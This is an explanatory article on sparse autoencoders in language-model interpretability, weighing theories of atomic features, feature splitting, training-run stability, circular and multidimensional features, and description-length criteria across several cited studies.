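At a width of 4,096, about 70% of the directions persist in all five larger SAEs. When Peng and colleagues compared activations instead of directions, the figures were 59.7% for Gemini and 66.4% for Nemotron. The number of persistent latents grows with width, as the theory predicts. Common latents are also more likely to persist. In a random pair of one persistent and one non-persistent latent from an SAE with 16,384 to 65,536 latents, the persistent one is more common 80% to 92% of the time.

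These results show that larger SAEs don't simply replace broad latents with narrow ones. But they don't confirm a specific number, because nobody knows K, C or the prevalences of the atoms. In simulations with known atoms and the correct K, latents persisted far more often than in real models. With 4,096 atoms in 512 dimensions, about 94% to 96% of latents had partners with matching activations in every larger SAE, even at a stricter threshold of 0.8. The lower rates in real models could come from the wrong sparsity, from training that falls short of the optimum, or from activations that aren't exact sums of atoms.

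The threshold of 0.7 also lets composites count as persistent, because a latent that is half "blue" and half "square" just passes as a match for "blue".

The second prediction is that SAEs trained on different datasets share the atoms that are common in both datasets. Peng and colleagues trained SAEs with 16,384 latents on five collections of text, including one built only from datasets that use Wikipedia and one built from datasets that don't. Between 26% and 59% of directions had matches across collections. One collection contains all the others, and this overlap may explain part of the higher figures.

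For comparison, they computed the principal components of each collection, which are perpendicular directions chosen to capture as much variance as possible. At most 15% of these matched, and the median was 1%. The SAEs' agreement therefore doesn't follow automatically from using the same embedding model. But this baseline is fairly easy to beat, because principal components that capture similar amounts of variance can rotate freely when the data change.

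The third prediction is that large enough SAEs recover parents and children together. Peng and colleagues tested this on the one-letter and two-letter prefixes of words, the continents and countries of cities, and the biological classification of species. For each category, they chose the latent that identified it best on half of the examples and measured its F1 score on the other half. At every level of all three hierarchies, the average score was highest at a width of 65,536 or 131,072.

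This improvement would be surprising if broad latents disappeared as SAEs grew. Part of it may come from having more latents to choose from, since the largest SAE has 256 times as many as the smallest. More direct evidence shows that broad and narrow latents coexist in the same dictionary. The largest Gemini SAE has 114,762 pairs in which one latent was active on most of the texts that activated another, narrower one. One chain of these pairs runs from "food" to "potatoes" to "hash browns".

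The fourth prediction in *A Theory of Atomic Features and Four Testable Predictions* is that SAEs trained on different embedding models share features. In the largest Gemini and Nemotron SAEs, about 11,000 latents, or about 8% of each dictionary, have a counterpart in the other SAE whose activations correlate with theirs at 0.7 or more. Lowering the threshold to 0.5 raises the share to 21% and adds the pairs for trade tariffs and trigonometric half-angle identities.

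### The latent that disappears and returns

According to the theory, a parent latent lost to splitting should return in a wider SAE. The clearest example is words that begin with "a". For each two-letter prefix, the table shows the share of words that activate the best "a" latent in each of three Gemini SAEs.

| Width | Active latents | "ah" | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 32 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
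| 2,048 | 32 | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 128 | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |

In the SAE with 2,048 latents, separate latents for "ab", "ap" and "as" activate on most of the words that the "a" latent misses. The largest SAE has these narrower latents as well as a general "a" latent.

However, the largest SAE, in the third row, also has four times as many active latents as the SAE in the second. When Peng and colleagues retrained the smaller SAEs with 128 active latents, the dip disappeared. They conclude that splitting may mostly result from allowing too few active latents. If so, the "a" latent may have returned because more latents could be active, not because the dictionary was wider.

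The theorems assume a single correct K, whereas the main experiments use three values. Peng and colleagues also ran the comparisons with k = 128 throughout, which may be closer to the theory, by replacing each smaller SAE with one that had 128 active latents. Persistence fell in five of six cases. At a width of 4,096, it fell from 72.6% to 58.7% for Gemini and from 69.4% to 63.6% for Nemotron. The best k for recovering a parent may therefore not be the best for keeping directions stable.

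### Molecules made of atoms

Peng and colleagues use the word "molecule" for a learned direction that combines several atoms. They illustrate the idea by varying the number of latents an SAE has for three atoms, "pet", "cat" and "dog". With one latent, the best direction is mostly "pet" with smaller, equal amounts of "cat" and "dog", and it is active on every pet. With two, the best directions are "pet" plus "cat" and "pet" plus "dog". Neither is active on all pets, so "pet" seems to be missing even though both directions contain it. With three latents, the SAE can learn each atom separately.

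The first two stages follow the same arithmetic as the base64 example. The third stage needs an extra active latent as well as an extra dictionary entry, because every cat now activates both "pet" and "cat". If k is too small, an SAE will therefore stay at the second stage no matter how many latents it has.

The "a" latents fit this pattern. Peng and colleagues expressed the directions in smaller SAEs as weighted sums of directions from the largest one, which they used as stand-ins for atoms. At width 512, the general latent is 0.91 times "a" plus small amounts of the two-letter prefixes. At width 2,048, the "ab" latent is 0.85 times "ab" plus 0.36 times "a". Because directions for related prefixes are almost perpendicular in the largest SAE, this "ab" molecule has a cosine similarity of about 0.85 with the "ab" stand-in. It would easily pass the persistence test, so a persistent latent need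 not be an atom.

The model also accounts for some polysemantic latents. One latent in the Gemini SAE with 4,096 latents is active on mathematical transforms, on electrical transformers and on the question "are autobots stronger than decepticons?", which refers to the Transformers franchise. A greedy search for directions in the largest SAE rebuilt this latent's direction with 17 terms and a cosine similarity of 0.975. The five largest positive weights were on latents for these concepts:

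| Stand-in for an atom | Weight |
|---|---|
| The word "transform" | 0.68 |
| The Transformers franchise | 0.20 |
| Change | 0.17 |
| Electrical transformers | 0.16 |
| Combining geometric transformations | 0.06 |

The fit is very close, whereas even the best 17 of 131,072 random directions would leave most of the latent unexplained. But a latent's direction and its activations don't always match. Many texts that activate the "change" latent in the largest SAE don't activate the "transform" latent, even though the "transform" latent's direction contains "change". The fit also includes 12 other terms, some possibly with negative weights, so the latent is less tidy than the five concepts suggest.

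If related latents have similar directions because they share an atom, the similarity should fade once the SAE separates that atom. In Anthropic's SAEs for Claude 3 Sonnet, the latents for Alcatraz and the Presidio lie close to the one for the Golden Gate Bridge, and Peng and colleagues would expect them to share an atom for San Francisco. In their own SAEs, the median cosine similarity among 22 Gemini latents for prefixes that begin with "a" fell from 0.144 at a width of 32,768 to 0.008 at 131,072, about what random directions would give. They infer that Anthropic's sparsity penalty was too high. But their wider SAE also had twice as many active latents, so this comparison can't separate the effect of width from that of sparsity.

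The use of stand-ins limits what these decompositions can establish. Each latent in the largest SAE is a single atom by construction, because the method expresses it in terms of itself. Meta-SAEs do the reverse and treat latents in wide SAEs as the composites. Peng and colleagues describe the molecular model as illustrative and leave a systematic test to future work. They also suggest testing it on residual streams, where most of the evidence for absorption and composition comes from. An embedding summarises a whole text for comparison, whereas a residual stream also carries intermediate results that later layers need, so the theory might fit one better than the other.

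### Agreement between training runs

If a model has one set of atoms, two SAEs that differ only in their random seed should find many of the same latents. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose found less agreement than this might suggest between pairs of TopK SAEs trained on the same data in the same order. They counted a latent as shared only if its encoder and decoder directions both matched it to the same latent in the other SAE, each with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. With 32,768 latents on a feed-forward layer of Pythia 160M, a small language model, 42% were shared. In Llama 3 8B, 30% were shared by the same test.

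The share of latents without a counterpart fell only slowly as more SAEs were trained. Among nine SAEs for the Pythia layer, about 35% of the latents in any one had no counterpart in the other eight. Many of these were still interpretable, such as one that responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Being interpretable therefore doesn't show that a latent is one of the model's atoms.

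Agreement fell as SAEs became wider, and Paulo and Belrose conclude that SAEs diverge with scale. The recovery principle could also explain the drop, since it guarantees that wider SAEs have more atoms in common but that these atoms make up a smaller share of the dictionary. In the seed comparison for Gemini, the share of matched latents falls from 91.8% at width 512 to 54.5% at width 32,768, while their number rises from 470 to 17,856. At width 32,768, almost as many latents persist in both of the wider SAEs as match across seeds, so most of the instability at that width has little to do with splitting.

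This makes the two sets of findings compatible, but the theory then explains little about the latents that don't match. They could be rare atoms, with each SAE learning a different subset, or molecules, or directions with no special status in the model. Paulo and Belrose found that the most common latents tended to be shared and the rarest tended not to be, which fits the rare-atom explanation. However, a significant number of unshared latents were active more often than typical shared ones.

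Their other results fit this theory less well. Allowing more active latents reduced agreement, although having too few active latents is supposed to be a main cause of molecules. Longer training increased agreement, which suggests that some of the differences come from unfinished training. Agreement was also higher among SAEs trained with an L1 penalty than among TopK SAEs, even at similar sparsity. The training method therefore affects whether an SAE finds a repeatable set of latents, regardless of what the model contains.

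In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) measured how often the same latent reappears when an SAE is retrained with a different seed. They trained 96 TopK SAEs, each with 16,384 latents, on layer 7 of GPT-2, changing only the seed. For each latent in one SAE, they counted how many of the other SAEs had a latent with a decoder similarity of at least 0.7. On average, a latent had a match in about 75% of the other SAEs, but few latents were near that average. Many reappeared in almost every SAE, and a smaller group in almost none. The 75% average is higher than the 42% for Pythia partly because this test ignores encoders, though the models and layers also differ.

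Removing stable latents did much more damage to the reconstruction and to GPT-2's next-token predictions than removing unstable ones, even though Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable latents. They removed more of these because unstable latents were active less often, on 0.18% of tokens on average compared with 0.44% for stable ones. Unstable latents also responded more often to surface patterns such as punctuation or fragments of words. The word "substring" appeared in 38.9% of their automatic explanations and in 11.3% of those for stable latents.

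This supports the idea of a repeatable core of latents, which accounts for most of what an SAE contributes. It also weakens the claim that the remaining latents are atomic features that a larger dictionary would find. Individual unstable latents don't reappear across runs, but as a group they span a similar region of activation space each time, with fewer effective dimensions than the stable ones. In synthetic data with features confined to a few dimensions, SAEs recovered the region those features spanned but not the individual features. SAEs trained with different seeds seem to divide the same region along different axes. If GPT-2 has no preferred axes in that region, changing the SAE's width or sparsity won't reveal a unique set of atomic features there.

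### A second theory of atoms

*Towards Atoms of Large Language Models* (Hu, Cao and colleagues, 2025) starts from the question of how to measure angles between activations. A language model multiplies its final activation vectors by a matrix of output weights to compute its predictions. Stretching or skewing all the vectors changes the angles between them, but adjusting the matrix to compensate keeps every prediction the same. The angles therefore reflect an arbitrary choice of coordinates as well as what the model represents.

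Their solution is the atomic inner product, which measures angles so that the atoms are perpendicular. If D is the matrix whose columns are the atoms, the atomic inner product of two vectors u and v is uᵀ(DDᵀ)⁻¹v. When there are more atoms than dimensions, the atoms can only be approximately perpendicular. Atoms are then defined as directions that reproduce the activations, with only a few active at a time and only small inner products between them. This is stricter than Peng and colleagues' condition, which is only that small groups of atoms don't nearly cancel.

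Measuring the angles under this definition requires knowing the atoms, so in practice Hu and colleagues replace DDᵀ with the average of kkᵀ over 100,000 activation vectors k. This replacement is exact, up to a constant factor, if all atoms have the same average squared strength and no two ever occur together. Real features differ greatly in frequency and often occur together, so the estimate could be fairly inaccurate.

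As evidence for this inner product, they compared activations for 128 randomly chosen entities in several families of language models. The typical angle between activations was well away from 90 degrees under the ordinary inner product and about 90 under the new one. But almost any set of vectors would show this change, because dividing out the average of kkᵀ removes any direction that dominates the data, and in thousands of dimensions the resulting vectors are nearly perpendicular on average. The result shows that the ordinary angles were skewed but gives little reason to think that the activations consist of atoms.

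Hu and colleagues judge candidate units by two criteria, faithfulness and stability. Faithfulness, R², is the share of activation variance the units explain. Stability, q*, is based on a result from compressed sensing, the recovery of sparse signals from few measurements. If at most K units are active and no two have an inner product above 1/(2K − 1), each activation has only one sparse description in those units. With K = 10, for example, the limit is about 0.053. q* is the largest quantile of the data at which this condition still holds. It doesn't measure whether the units would reappear with another random seed.

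On entities from a dataset of factual statements, neurons had an R² of 100% but a q* of only 0.5%. Ordinary SAE features had an R² of 48.8% and a q* of 68.2%. The new units had an R² of about 99.9% and a q* of 99.8%, averaged over the layers of Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. Hu and colleagues conclude that these units are close to ideal atoms.

They found the units with SAEs that set every latent below a threshold to zero. A theorem shows that such an SAE can reproduce the model's activations exactly if its decoder contains the atoms and its encoder uses the new inner product. The theorem assumes that the weakest active atom isn't too much weaker than the strongest. If K = 10 and no two atoms have an inner product above 0.01, the weakest must be at least 19% as strong as the strongest. The weakest occurrences of a feature would violate this assumption.

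The theorem is also weaker than the term "identifiability" suggests. It assumes the atoms are already in the decoder and shows that the SAE then works. It doesn't show that training will find them, or that no other dictionary would work equally well. The compressed sensing result is similarly limited. It proves that a given dictionary describes each activation in only one way, but not that only one dictionary is suitable. The uniqueness theorem of Peng and colleagues directly addresses whether other dictionaries would be suitable, but only under the richness premise.

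The near-perfect scores might also come from memorisation. Hu and colleagues found that accurate reconstruction required wider SAEs as the number of training activations grew, and they infer that more data contain more atoms. But Dorrell's analysis of the L1 loss suggests that a wide enough dictionary can instead devote latents to individual activation vectors. Such a dictionary could also be sparse and accurate, and its latents would look highly specific. If the model has a fixed number of atoms, the width needed for a good fit should eventually stop growing as the data increase. If the latents are memorising entities, the width should keep growing, and the SAE should reconstruct unfamiliar entities much less well.

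## Features that need more than one dimension

Every candidate for a basic unit so far has been a single direction with a varying strength, but some properties may need more than one dimension. The days of the week run in a cycle, for example, and a model could represent them as points on a circle, which takes two dimensions. An SAE would then need several latents, each covering part of the circle. A "Wednesday" latent would be one piece of a larger feature, rather than an atom or a sum of simpler features.

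### When a feature can't be divided

*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) allows a feature to assign several numbers to an input instead of one. The paper calls such a feature reducible if rotating and shifting the axes can split these numbers into two parts that are either statistically independent or never active together. If the latitude and longitude of place names are independent, for example, they are two features. Dog breeds exclude one another, so "breed" reduces to one feature per breed.

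Points spread evenly around a circle fail both tests. On a circle of radius 1, a first coordinate of 0.6 means that the second must be 0.8 or −0.8, so the two are not independent, and rotating the axes doesn't change this. No straight line passes through more than two of the points, so the circle also isn't a set of simpler features that are active one at a time. The circle is therefore irreducible, a term that extends the statistical sense of "atomic" from directions to planes and larger subspaces. Real activations only approximate these conditions, so Engels and colleagues score how closely a feature meets them.

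They searched for multidimensional features among SAE latents. The sparsity penalty discourages an SAE from using two latents on every input, so it should cover a circle with many latents, and neighbouring ones should have similar decoder directions. They therefore grouped latents by cosine similarity, rebuilt activations from one group at a time and examined the resulting shapes. Among 1,000 groups from GPT-2, those for weekdays, months and years of the twentieth century formed circles in the right order and ranked 9th, 28th and 15th respectively for irreducibility.

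### Testing whether the model uses the circle

Engels and colleagues then gave models problems such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B solved 31 of 49 weekday problems and 125 of 144 month problems, and Llama 3 8B solved 29 and 143. GPT-2 solved only 8 and 10, even though it also has circular representations of weekdays and months.

For the two larger models, they fitted a plane in which the activations at the day's token formed a circle. They then moved the activation to another day's point on that circle and replaced everything outside the plane with its average over all the prompts. In early layers, this shifted the answer almost as much as replacing the token's whole activation with one from a prompt about the other day. In Mistral 7B, the plane found through SAE latents worked nearly as well as the fitted one, and it still worked two layers earlier, where the fitted plane had no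 effect.

These edits are strong evidence that the plane encodes the day of the week, but weaker evidence that the plane is a single unit. A later layer could have seven separate detectors, one for each day, and still respond to the edits in the same way. The detectors would need a threshold, because no purely linear probe in the plane can give a nonzero output for Monday and zero for the other six days.

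### Covering a circle with single directions

Suppose activations are spread evenly around a circle of radius 1, and an SAE has n evenly spaced decoder directions. If only one latent can be active, the inputs with the largest error lie halfway between two directions, 180/n degrees from each. Their squared error, at the best activation value, is the squared sine of that angle. If two neighbouring latents can be active, they reconstruct every point exactly, but L0 rises from 1 to 2 on almost every input.

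| Directions | Worst squared error, one active | Largest L1 norm, two active |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.50 | 1.41 |
| 8 | 0.15 | 1.08 |
| 16 | 0.04 | 1.02 |

Adding latents therefore helps in both cases. With one active latent, doubling the total number of latents cuts the worst error to about a quarter. The error is already zero with two active latents, but adding more latents to the dictionary still lowers the L1 penalty towards 1.

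The position of each latent on this circle is arbitrary. Turning all 16 directions by ten degrees leaves the average loss unchanged, so another training run could produce different latents that work equally well. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* that this is one reason SAEs trained on the same model learn different latents. This explanation would also fit the GPT-2 experiments in which unstable latents spanned a similar region in every run.

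A meta-SAE could misdescribe such latents by rebuilding all 16 directions from four perpendicular or opposite meta-latents, using at most two at a time. Most of the latents would then look like combinations of two more basic directions, even though the meta-latents' directions are just as arbitrary. Peng and colleagues' uniqueness theorem doesn't cover this case, because their postulate excludes a circle centred on zero. Non-negative strengths can reach every point on such a circle only if some of the directions can cancel out.

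### Two mechanisms that force splitting

Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, extend the covering argument to any number of dimensions. Suppose a feature fills a sphere of radius t in d dimensions, and at most k latents can be active, where k is less than d. To keep every reconstruction within a distance ε of its input, an SAE needs at least

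N ≥ C(t/ε)^((d − k)/k)

latents, where C doesn't depend on ε. On a circle with one active latent, the exponent is 1, so halving the allowed distance doubles the bound, as in the table. In six dimensions with one active latent, halving it multiplies the bound by 32. With two active latents the factor is 4, and with three it is 2. Once six can be active, six directions span the whole space and the bound no longer applies. An ordinary SAE needs a few more, since its activations can't be negative.

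Geometry therefore forces splitting only when fewer latents can be active than the feature has dimensions. The second mechanism is the L1 penalty, which favours splitting even without such a limit. Latents along a feature's d perpendicular axes leave a residual that points between them, as separate latents for blue and square do, so adding a latent in that direction lowers the loss. With λ scaled as in Dorrell's analysis, the residual has length λ√d when all d latents are active.

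Dalili and Mahdavi prove that a dictionary with just the axes and some inactive spare latents is therefore not optimal. They argue that the pressure to use more latents continues until every input lies within an angle of about λ/t of some latent, which takes on the order of (t/λ)^(d − 1) latents for a d-dimensional feature. If λ is a tenth of t, that is around ten latents for a circle and 100,000 for a six-dimensional feature, up to a constant factor.

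They conclude that the objective drives trained SAEs into this regime, but their proof doesn't establish this. It assumes inputs of fixed length and gives each one the best possible activations, whereas a real SAE has to compute them with its encoder. The loss is also flat at the start of the path to a lower value, because a spare latent must rotate some way before it becomes active, so gradient training might never take that path.

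Splitting under an L1 penalty also doesn't show that a feature is irreducible. Colour and shape are independent but leave the same kind of residual, so an SAE could tile a plane that holds two separate features just as it could tile one that holds a single circle.

### Latents with several directions

As a remedy, Dalili and Mahdavi propose the Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoder (SASA), which uses groups of directions as its units. The encoder computes several numbers for each group and keeps only the groups with the largest overall activation. Within an active group, the numbers can take any values without a sparsity penalty, but a separate penalty discourages groups from using more dimensions than they need. The GPT-2 version has 2,048 groups of six directions, with ten groups active on each input.

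For a single feature on a sphere, the best solution provably uses one group, provided the group has enough dimensions. The solution is unique except for which group it uses and how the axes inside it are rotated. The number of training examples needed grows with the square of the feature's dimension, instead of exponentially. Needing fewer examples speeds up training because collecting activations takes most of the time. For a million tokens of Mistral 7B, it took about 197 seconds, compared with about 8 for the SAE's own computations.

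On GPT-2, SASA explained 98.8% of the variance, compared with 99.1% for an existing SAE trained on twice as many tokens. On Mistral 7B, SASA explained 98.6% with 80 active entries, while the baseline explained 96.7% with 285. Both baselines came from other researchers, so the grouping was not the only difference.

In a fairer test, with all the SAEs trained on the same GPT-2 data, SASA's mean absorption score was 0.046, compared with 0.114 for a TopK SAE, the best of five ordinary designs. The two had almost equal interpretability scores, but SASA's reconstruction was slightly worse. Part of the drop in absorption may be an artefact of the measure, which is based on cases where a letter's latents fail to detect it. All six entries in an active SASA group are normally nonzero, whether or not each is relevant, so the measure may miss some of these failures.

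One SASA group responds to days, months, years and seasons. It uses six directions, whereas the three groups that Engels and colleagues found for days, months and years contain 35 latents in total. But the SASA group probably contains several features. A word that names a day rarely names a month as well, so a feature covering both is reducible by Engels and colleagues' definition.

The proof considers one feature at a time, so it doesn't rule this out. A limit on the number of active groups could even encourage it, since putting "blue" and "square" in the same group lets another group be active. SASA removes the pressure to split a circle, but it doesn't ensure that each group holds exactly one irreducible feature.

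### Whether curved features use up a dictionary

If an SAE can always lower its loss by adding latents to a frequently occurring circular feature, it may do so instead of learning rare features. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (Michaud, Gorton and McGrath, 2025) models this as a problem of allocating latents among features. (A manifold here is a smooth curve or surface.) In this model, the frequency of the i-th most common feature is proportional to i^−(1 + α), and giving a feature n latents reduces its loss to n^−β.

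When β is larger than α, adding latents to the same feature soon stops helping, and the number of features found grows in proportion to the dictionary's size. When β is smaller than α, common manifolds take a growing share of the latents, and the number of features found is proportional to N^((1 + β)/(1 + α)) for a dictionary of N latents. With α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, a dictionary ten times as wide finds only about five times as many features. In one simulation, only the most common feature was a manifold, yet 100 million latents found just 3 million features.

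The shape of the features determines whether real SAEs behave like this. On spheres of fixed radius in six to eight dimensions, Michaud and colleagues measured a β of about 0.05, low enough to cause the problem. But when the radius varied between 0.5 and 2, the loss stopped improving at about two latents per dimension, one for each sign. They consider varying radii more realistic, because features differ in intensity.

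The encoder probably explains this change. If the encoder subtracts 0.45 from each dot product, a ReLU latent on a circle activates for points within 26 degrees of its direction at radius 0.5 but within 77 degrees at radius 2, so it can't stay specific to a narrow arc. JumpReLU, which sets activations below a learned threshold to zero, has the same difficulty and gave the same result. TopK compares latents with one another, so it could choose the nearest direction at any radius, but the experiments on these shapes didn't include it.

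The frequency data don't settle the question either. In two Gemma Scope SAEs, latent frequency fell as a power of rank, with exponents of −0.57 and −0.74, from which Michaud and colleagues infer an α of about 0.5 to 0.7. By their formula, however, the exponent should equal −(1 + α), which would make α negative and tiling less of a concern. They also warn that absorption, composition and tiling could distort these frequencies.

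Finally, they checked for latents packed closely together. Few active Gemma Scope latents had a neighbour with a cosine similarity near 1, which is evidence against very fine tiling. Coarser tiling is still possible, because 16 latents evenly spaced on a circle have a cosine similarity of only 0.92 with their nearest neighbours.

### Seven days or a continuous ring

Covering a circle requires ever more latents only if activations occur all the way around it. Engels and colleagues found some evidence that they do. In Mistral 7B, the activation for "very early on Monday" lay slightly towards Sunday, and the activation for "very late on Monday" lay slightly towards Tuesday.

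Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, reproduced such shifts in Llama 3.1 8B but interpreted them differently. Clock times moved the activation by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", moved it by similar amounts. When the researchers moved the activation up to halfway towards the next day in prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around", the predicted hour changed by less than 0.02. An equally large change outside the plane, along a direction separating early from late, shifted the prediction by one to two hours.

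Other positions between the days also appeared to have no meaning. When a prompt expressed uncertainty between two days, the activation mostly moved inwards along the line for one of them rather than round the circle towards the other. When the activation was moved steadily round the circle at an early layer, the model's later activity changed little near each day and rapidly in between. In web text, different contexts shifted all seven days together. After the researchers subtracted this shift, the activations formed seven clusters.

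If Gupta and colleagues are right, seven latents could represent the days of the week, one for each spoke, with each latent's activation giving the distance along its spoke. More latents would add little. The seven would then resemble mutually exclusive one-dimensional features that happen to share a plane, and "Wednesday" would again be a candidate for an atomic feature. The circular order could be a by-product of correlations in the training text, a possibility for which Gupta and colleagues cite Prieto and colleagues.

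Days are an unusually favourable case for this view because there are only seven. Gupta and colleagues didn't test continuous properties such as colour, and they caution that regions of low sensitivity may not reliably mark the states a model uses.

### How many features are like this

Bhalla and colleagues call manifolds "ubiquitous" in language models. They placed different ages, temperatures, colours and other values in template sentences, and found that Llama 3.1 8B's activations formed smooth curves and surfaces. Because they chose concepts that vary continuously, the result shows that such shapes exist for several familiar properties, but not what share of all features they make up.

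They also examined how five types of SAE represent these shapes. Ideally, a small fixed set of latents would span the whole manifold, but the SAEs used many more latents than the manifold had dimensions, and the latents' ranges partly overlapped. To represent calendar years, most SAEs had some latents for the final digit, which activated every ten years, and others for the decade. If digit and decade are independent, this part of the representation is reducible, and the latents correspond to real parts of it.

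Engels and colleagues grouped latents by decoder similarity, so their search may have missed some irreducible features. In a small test with colours, days and temperature, Bhalla and colleagues found that grouping by decoder similarity failed to put the right latents together, but grouping by patterns of joint activation worked. They also used the second method to find an unfamiliar manifold for the degree of measurement error in scientific text.

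Dalili and Mahdavi offer broader evidence from GPT-2. They divided activations into 256 clusters and fitted a 16-dimensional subspace to each. Combining up to 16 of these subspaces for each activation captured 84% of the variance, while one fixed 256-dimensional space captured 74%. But the first method would also capture more variance if the features were sparse and one-dimensional, since different features are active on different inputs.

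Most features may still be one-dimensional. Engels and colleagues say there may be "truly not that many" irreducible features of higher dimension, but they also suggest that their method may have been too weak or that they may have failed to interpret some of its results. Their revised hypothesis doesn't require many multidimensional features, since it treats a one-dimensional feature as the simplest case. A property such as "written in Arabic script" has no obvious second coordinate. For such features, the question remains whether a latent's single direction is basic or a combination of others.

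## How to tell which of two decompositions is more basic

Meta-SAEs and the molecular model lead to opposite conclusions about which directions are the parts. Bussmann and colleagues rebuilt the latents of a wide GPT-2 dictionary from directions like those in narrower dictionaries, which makes "German" a part of "Einstein". Peng and colleagues rebuilt the latents of narrow dictionaries from directions in their widest one, which makes the Transformers franchise a part of a broad latent for transformation. If parts are more basic than the wholes they form, the two methods can't both identify the basic directions of the same model.

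### Why a good fit doesn't settle it

For the nine coloured shapes, the attribute directions can rebuild the pair directions exactly, and vice versa. The direction for a blue square is the sum of the directions for blue and square. Conversely, subtracting the average of all nine objects from the average of the three blue ones gives the direction for blue minus the average colour. If the decoder offset already supplies the average object, a "blue" latent has to contribute only this difference.

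Real dictionaries fit each other less neatly, and comparing how well they fit can mislead. Peng and colleagues' 17 directions account for 95% of the squared length of the "transform" latent, while meta-latents, averaging four per latent, account for 55% of the variance of the GPT-2 latents. But there are about 2²⁴¹ ways to pick 17 directions out of 131,072, and only about 2⁴⁰ ways to pick 4 out of 2,304. Because the closer fit came from a search over far more combinations, and on a different model, choosing between the decompositions requires some other criterion.

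### Counting bits

According to the minimum description length principle, the better of two equally accurate explanations is the one that takes fewer bits to write down. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, apply this to SAEs by treating a dictionary as a code for sending activation vectors to someone else. The sender transmits the dictionary once. For each input, the sender then transmits which latents are active and how strongly, which takes at most about

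L0 × (B + log₂ D) bits

for a dictionary of D latents with B bits per activation. A GPT-2 SAE with 25,000 latents, an L0 of 65 and 7 bits per activation needs 1,405 bits per token. Sending all 768 entries of the activation vector directly would take 5,376, although the SAE's message is less accurate, since it loses 7% of the variance.

The sparsest dictionary isn't the shortest. With one latent for every possible text of 128 tokens, L0 would be 1, but naming the latent would take about 2,000 bits. (The paper's figure of 13,993 appears to multiply this by the 7 bits for the activation instead of adding them.)

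For the coloured shapes, naming one of three colours and one of three shapes takes log₂ 3 + log₂ 3 = 3.17 bits, the same as naming one of nine pairs (log₂ 9). The dictionary of attributes stores six directions instead of nine, so its total description is shorter, even though its L0 is 2 rather than 1.

This advantage doesn't grow with the data, so a small saving on each input can eventually cancel it. Storing three directions in GPT-2's 768 dimensions takes 18,432 bits at eight bits per number. Suppose colour and shape are slightly correlated, so that knowing one saves a thousandth of a bit in naming the other. The pair dictionary would then make up the difference after about 18 million inputs, unless the code for separate attributes also used the correlation.

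The result also depends on the code. The table gives the bits per coloured shape under three codes, when every attribute has strength 1.

| What the sender transmits | Six attribute latents | Nine pair latents |
|---|---|---|
| One colour and one shape, or one pair | 3.17 | 3.17 |
| The number of each active latent | 5.17 | 3.17 |
| A yes or no for every latent | 5.51 | 4.53 |

Ayonrinde and colleagues use the last kind of code, with a separate yes or no for each latent, because they want people to understand each latent without checking the others, a property they call independent additivity. But coding red, green and blue separately doesn't use the fact that each object has exactly one colour. This lengthens the code more for the attributes than for the pairs, so the pairs have the shorter code.

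When properties don't exclude one another, the same code can favour separate latents. Suppose two independent properties each occur on 10% of inputs, and so occur together on 1%. Two latents, one for each property, take 0.938 bits per input. Three latents, one for each property alone and one for both together, take 0.954. If the properties instead occur together on 5% of inputs, and each still occurs on 10%, the three latents take 0.859 bits, fewer than the two. L0 is lower with three latents in both cases, so sparsity favours adding the combined latent either way, while description length at least limits when it is added.

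A code can also use hierarchy, so that the sender mentions "bird" only when "animal" is active. This always takes fewer bits than having separate latents for birds and for all other animals. In such a code, "German" and "Einstein" could both be units.

Ayonrinde and colleagues tested the principle on images of handwritten digits, using SAEs of many widths with the same reconstruction error. Very wide, sparse SAEs learned latents that resembled whole digits, and narrow, dense ones learned small fragments. An SAE between these extremes gave the shortest description, and its latents represented strokes that several digits share. Strokes are plausible parts of digits, but these SAEs were trained on images rather than a network's activations, so the result doesn't show which features a model uses.

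The principle only weakly supports treating the GPT-2 meta-SAE's latents as more basic. Storing the 49,152 decoder directions at eight bits per number takes about 302 million bits. The meta-latents and their activations would add about 18 million. Because they explain 55% of the variance, each number in the remainder would take roughly 0.58 fewer bits if the numbers are normally distributed. That saves 22 million bits in all, for a net saving of little more than 1%. The opposite decomposition can't shorten a list of directions, because 131,072 directions take more space than the 4,096 they reconstruct, so a wide dictionary has to make up for its length by describing the activations better.

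### Whether the parts occur apart

Peng and colleagues illustrate another criterion with a person who sees a tree beside a sidewalk every day and coins the word "sidewalktree". That one word is enough until the person has to describe a tree on its own, which requires a second word, "nosidewalk". The vocabulary is then no smaller than one with "tree" and "sidewalk", and describing the tree takes two words instead of one. If two things occur separately and at different strengths, a vocabulary with a word for each is better than one with a word for the combination.

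Researchers could test whether a "blue square" latent combines two more basic directions by collecting activations from inputs that contain blue squares. If blue and square vary separately in strength, these activations spread over a plane. If their ratio is fixed, the activations lie on a line, and the data give no reason to prefer two directions to one.

Texts about Germany or science often don't mention Einstein, so the test gives good reason to treat "German" and "science" as separate features. But texts about Einstein nearly always involve both, so few cases could show what direction, if any, belongs to Einstein alone.

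The latents an SAE learns can't substitute for this test. Dorrell shows that in a dictionary that minimises the L1 loss, no latent turns on only while another is active. A "labrador" latent that fires only alongside a "dog" latent breaks this rule, so the loss pushes the SAE to divide the hierarchy differently, whatever the model does. So if a wide SAE has no general "dog" latent, that isn't evidence that "dog" is a compound of breeds.

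Whether parts occur separately also depends on which texts are used. Dorrell found that real SAEs satisfy the conditions for an optimum on their training data but increasingly violate them on datasets less like it. Researchers could write texts with unusual combinations, such as a French baker named Einstein. If the "German" component were still present at full strength, the model would probably be adding it to every mention of the name, in which case no choice of text could separate the two.

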